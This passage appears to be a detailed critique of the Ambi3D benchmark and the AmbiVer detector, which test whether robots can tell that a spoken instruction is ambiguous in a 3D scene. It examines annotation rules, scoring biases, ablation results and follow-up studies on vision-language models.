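The rule makes the labels more reliable, but it leaves the benchmark short of borderline cases, such as rooms where one chair is slightly larger than the rest, or mistakes that some people would call hazardous and others a nuisance. Researchers on software requirements treat disagreement between readers as a warning, whereas this rule removes the sentence. A detector's score on Ambi3D therefore probably overstates how well the detector would do on everything people say to robots. The appendix on annotation doesn't report how many instructions the rule removed, so the size of the overstatement is hard to estimate.

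Ambiguous instructions also had to pass a second vote, which required at least two annotators to choose the same type. An instruction can fit several types at once, so three annotators could each correctly pick a different one. The vote would then remove the instruction even though they agreed that it was ambiguous. Ding and colleagues argue that this vote doesn't introduce errors because types can coexist. That may be true of the labels, but the vote can still remove instructions that are unclear in several ways.

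### Whether the labels follow harm

The paper's other examples of the four types, like the order to move the comfortable couch, involve little danger. An ordinary mistake in opening the kitchen cabinets or adjusting the pillow on the bed probably wouldn't hurt anyone or break anything.

The instruction "Please open the kitchen cabinets" is labeled ambiguous on the grounds that the room has several cabinets. That is odd even under the uniqueness criterion, which requires a single target or a fixed set of targets. The plural normally refers to all the cabinets in the kitchen, and those are a fixed set.

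Harm doesn't explain the treatment of verbs either. The prompts already conflict over cleaning desks and tables. Ding and colleagues also count it as an error when their system flags "clean the floor" or fails to flag "adjust the window", though a badly adjusted window is hardly more dangerous than a badly cleaned floor. The difference seems to be that "adjust" suggests several distinct actions, such as opening or closing the window.

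The 3D models that Ding and colleagues used for comparison had to answer 0 if an instruction was "clear, precise, and safe to execute" and 1 if "any ambiguity type above is present". With two identical clean cups on a shelf, "Bring me the cup" gets a 1, because both cups match and nothing singles one out. Yet the prompt given to the models begins by saying to use "ambiguous" only for cases that require clarification or a risky guess. An instruction to switch on a soldering iron on a wooden desk fits neither answer, since it is unsafe but has none of the listed types of ambiguity.

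The labels therefore mostly follow the uniqueness criterion. Instance ambiguity makes up 46.0 per cent of the ambiguous instructions, attribute ambiguity 19.1 per cent and spatial ambiguity 15.1 per cent, and in all three the target is not unique. In the remaining 19.8 per cent, the action has conflicting interpretations. The paper's abstract similarly describes the task as deciding whether a command "has a single, unambiguous meaning within a given 3D scene".

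Later work on the same problem relies more explicitly on uniqueness. *SaaF* (2026), a method for finding objects in a 3D scene from a description, treats a request as ambiguous if it has several valid targets. *CLUE* (2026) locates ambiguity where an instruction matches several plausible objects in an image. *AmbiRefer3D*, a dataset of 47,085 samples, covers descriptions that could refer to more than one object in a 3D scene, which a model has to resolve by asking questions.

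Without a record of severity, a high score on Ambi3D can't show that a detector is safe. Suppose that 116 of the ambiguous instructions, or one in 100, are dangerous. A detector that missed all 116 and got everything else right would score 99.5 per cent. Annotators could fix this by separately rating whether each instruction is clear about what to do and how bad the worst plausible mistake would be. Ding and colleagues promise on their project page to release the data, and other researchers could then add these ratings.

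### How AmbiVer reaches a verdict

Ding and colleagues also built a detector called AmbiVer, which collects evidence about the room before it judges the instruction:

1. It splits the instruction into a target, the target's attributes, its relations to other objects and an action.
2. It selects about 100 frames from a video of the room, so that they show it from different positions.
3. An object detector looks for the target in each frame.
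4. The system merges detections that seem to show the same object from different positions.
5. It keeps up to six candidate objects and chooses the clearest picture of each.
6. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, receives the instruction, the pictures and a map of the room from above. It then gives the verdict.

The fourth step matters most for counting objects, because a single chair may appear in 40 frames. For each detection, the system draws a line from the camera through the object. It merges two detections from different frames if their lines pass within 30 centimetres of each other, the angle between the lines is at most 60 degrees, and the smaller detection covers more than a fifth of the area of the larger one.

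Those settings work better for couches than for vials. If the extract and the anaesthetic stand 10 centimetres apart on the surgeon's tray, a line to one always passes within 10 centimetres of a line to the other, so the system would tend to merge the two vials into one candidate. The vision-language model might still detect both vials in a picture, but the list of candidates, which should show the duplicate, would contain only one.

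No step in AmbiVer estimates the harm a wrong choice could cause. The judging prompt mentions risky guesswork, so danger may affect the vision-language model's judgment, but the model has to infer that danger from the pictures.

### Scores on Ambi3D

Because the benchmark contains slightly more ambiguous instructions than clear ones, a program that always answered "ambiguous" would be right 52.5 per cent of the time. An earlier version of the paper gives these results for models with no training on Ambi3D:

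| Model | Accuracy | Ambiguous instructions caught | Clear instructions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-LLM | 49.16% | 13.28% | 88.87% |
| Chat-Scene | 47.73% | 17.58% | 81.12% |
| Video-3D LLM | 50.10% | 14.31% | 89.72% |
| LSceneLLM | 48.78% | 9.07% | 92.74% |
| LLaVA-3D | 64.21% | 73.17% | 54.29% |
| AmbiVer | 81.29% | 79.23% | 83.58% |
| Always answering "ambiguous" | 52.5% | 100% | 0% |

Four of the five 3D models did worse than a baseline that always gives the same answer, because they accepted almost everything. One would expect this from models trained to find the best match for a description.

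The scoring program may have exaggerated this bias. When a model wrote a sentence instead of a digit, the program first searched for words such as "clear" and "specific", and counted the answer as "unambiguous" if it found one, so "It is not clear which chair you mean" would count as "unambiguous". An answer that contained none of the program's listed words would also count as "unambiguous". The effect on the scores depends on how often the models failed to give a digit.

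AmbiVer scores only 66.16 per cent in the later version of the paper, while most of the 3D models remain near 50 per cent. AmbiVer still does better than always giving the same answer, but by about 14 points instead of 29. The later version also adds video models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

Training on part of Ambi3D made a large difference. The trained comparison models scored between 76.91 and 82.78 per cent on instructions that Ding and colleagues had held back, and AmbiVer scored 84.80 per cent, only two points more than the best of them. AmbiVer's score was almost 19 points higher than on the whole benchmark. A different selection of instructions is unlikely to explain so large a gap, so it probably reflects training too. In the earlier version, AmbiVer scored 83.29 per cent on the held-back instructions without training, only two points more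 than on the whole benchmark.

These gains show that models can learn the annotators' labels, but those labels barely depend on hazard, so the models may not have learned to recognise hazardous guesses.

### What the wording reveals by itself

Ding and colleagues also gave AmbiVer's vision-language model the instruction without pictures or a map. Its accuracy was 53.99 per cent, only about 1.5 points higher than always giving the same answer. The reported scores imply that it flagged about 58 per cent of the ambiguous instructions and 50 per cent of the clear ones.

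This is what we would expect from the argument for including the scene, since the same words can be clear in one room and unclear in another. The human experts' clear instructions make guessing harder because they mention objects that the room has several of.

But the result shows how one untrained model behaved, not how much the words can reveal. Attribute and action ambiguity together make up 38.9 per cent of the ambiguous instructions, and their prompts required telltale words such as "nice" and "handle". Suppose a program flagged exactly these instructions and called everything else clear. It would be right about 4,513 ambiguous instructions and all 10,480 clear ones:

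(4,513 + 10,480) / 22,081 ≈ 68%

That is slightly better than AmbiVer's 66.16 per cent, and it uses no information about the rooms. A real program would do worse, since clear instructions sometimes contain such words too. Still, the calculation shows that some of the ambiguity in Ambi3D can be detected from the text.

LLaVA-3D's results fit this explanation. It detected 96 per cent of the attribute ambiguities and 91 per cent of the action ambiguities, but only 60 per cent of the instance ambiguities, which depend on counting objects. The trained models may also have learned to recognise words that GPT-4o tends to use when it writes ambiguous orders. Ding and colleagues kept clear and ambiguous instructions about equally long, but they could still differ in wording. Training a model on the text alone would show how well those differences predict whether an instruction is labelled ambiguous.

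Another test in the earlier version measured the contribution of visual evidence by removing the map. Accuracy fell from 81.29 to 56.95 per cent, and the scores imply that the model flagged about 98 per cent of the ambiguous instructions and 89 per cent of the clear ones as ambiguous. Ding and colleagues explain that, without the map, the model could no longer confirm that an object was the only one of its kind.

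Without the merging step, accuracy was 58.59 per cent, but the model tended to make the opposite error, identifying only about a quarter of the ambiguous instructions. One likely reason is that the six most confident detections can all show the same chair, which excludes any other chairs.

### Missed ambiguities, false alarms and delay

AmbiVer still misses some ambiguous instructions and flags some clear ones as ambiguous. It sometimes misses the ambiguity in "bring me the cup" when there are several cups, because identical objects are hard to tell apart in a map and a few small pictures. It also misses the ambiguity in "the rightmost cabinet", where the answer depends on the observer's position. The instructions it wrongly flags include "turn on the smallest monitor", which has only one possible target.

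Accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, even though flagging the request for the smallest monitor as ambiguous leads only to an unnecessary question, while missing a second vial could be fatal.

AmbiVer takes an average of 7.5 seconds per instruction on a single high-end graphics card. The object detector takes about 5.0 seconds and the vision-language model about 2.5. The breakdown doesn't list time for scanning the room and building the 3D model behind the map. A robot would have to repeat both steps when somebody moved the objects.

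Ding and colleagues consider the delay acceptable for a robot that pauses to think before crossing a room. But if a surgeon is waiting for a vial, the robot could ask "Which one?" and hear the answer in less time than the check takes. The check doesn't interrupt anyone, so it makes more sense when most instructions are clear.

### A second set of scenes

To test whether AmbiVer works outside Ambi3D, Ding and colleagues wrote 2,079 instructions for seven scenes from another dataset, Mip-NeRF 360, including a garden and a tree stump. AmbiVer's accuracy was 71.52 per cent, compared with 66.16 per cent on Ambi3D. However, 1,337 of the new instructions are clear, so always answering "unambiguous" would score about 64 per cent. AmbiVer beat that by about 7 points, half its lead over the best constant answer on Ambi3D.

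The mix of ambiguities also differs greatly from Ambi3D's, although Ding and colleagues used the same annotation procedure. Of the 742 ambiguous instructions, 639 (86 per cent) have spatial ambiguity, compared with 15 per cent in Ambi3D. Another 103 have "part-whole ambiguity", which is not one of the paper's four types. Only three involve texture or several objects of the same kind. The second test therefore mainly covers phrases such as "to the left of" and provides almost no evidence about whether AmbiVer can find a second cup in an unfamiliar place.

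### Later tests and stronger models

Later experiments with other models help distinguish AmbiVer's weaknesses from those of vision-language models in general. In *Seeing Isn't Resolving*, Cecchinato, Inadumi and colleagues (2026) tested the same Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct model on 480 Japanese instructions to a robot, each with a photograph. They call an instruction ambiguous if more than one object in the image fits it.

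| Type of instruction | Share that the model judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Clear | 94.4% |
| Ambiguous because the object is left out, as in "Pass" | 100% |
| Ambiguous because of a pronoun, as in "Put it on the table" | 96.7% |
| Ambiguous because several objects share an attribute | 54.5% |
| Ambiguous because there are several objects of the same kind | 32.8% |

The model recognised almost every gap in the wording but missed two-thirds of the cases like the surgeon's, where the description is complete but two objects fit it. The last row covers only 58 instructions, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the difference is too large to be chance. An earlier version of AmbiVer caught 80 per cent of instance ambiguities with a model of the same family. This suggests that a list of candidates helps, although the two tests used different languages and images.

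Cecchinato and colleagues also measured how much earlier conversation helps, which Ambi3D leaves out. With the preceding dialogue, the model found the right object for 69.4 per cent of the ambiguous instructions, up from 37.9 per cent. The gain was 60 percentage points when the speaker had left out the object, but only 7 when the image contained several objects of the same kind.

Stronger models do better but don't solve the problem. Inadumi, Lee and Yoshino (2026), in *Recognizing Dialogue Ambiguity via Candidate Set Visual Grounding*, tested 18 vision-language models on dialogues that begin with a request such as "Can you pass me the drink?" After each turn, the model had to draw a box around every object the speaker could still mean. Its score, from 0 to 1, fell if it left out one of these objects or included any other.

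When several objects were still possible, two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 tied for the best score, 0.649. The best open model, Qwen3-VL with 32 billion parameters, scored 0.543. Human annotators who marked the same dialogues independently matched each other at about 0.94, so people largely agree on which objects remain possible. The models' scores may slightly understate how well they identified those objects, because a badly drawn box counts as a miss.

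The models' main error was leaving out objects that could still be the intended one, and larger open models were not consistently better at avoiding it. Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters was the best model at finding the intended object once the conversation had made clear which it was, with 82 per cent correct. But it scored only 0.441 at listing the objects that were still possible, below the 0.494 of its 4-billion-parameter version. It often narrowed the list to one or a few objects too early. A robot at the surgeon's tray with this fault could overlook the second vial when an order was unclear, even if it usually identified the right vial when the order was clear.

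Testoni, Plank and Fernández likewise found in *RAcQUEt* that large multimodal models were overconfident when a question about an image could refer to more than one thing.

Inadumi and colleagues recovered part of the loss by telling the models to identify the kind of object, list every plausible example and then remove those that the conversation ruled out. These instructions raised the share of possible objects that the largest open models found by 4 to 10 percentage points. The smallest models given the instructions gained less or got worse.
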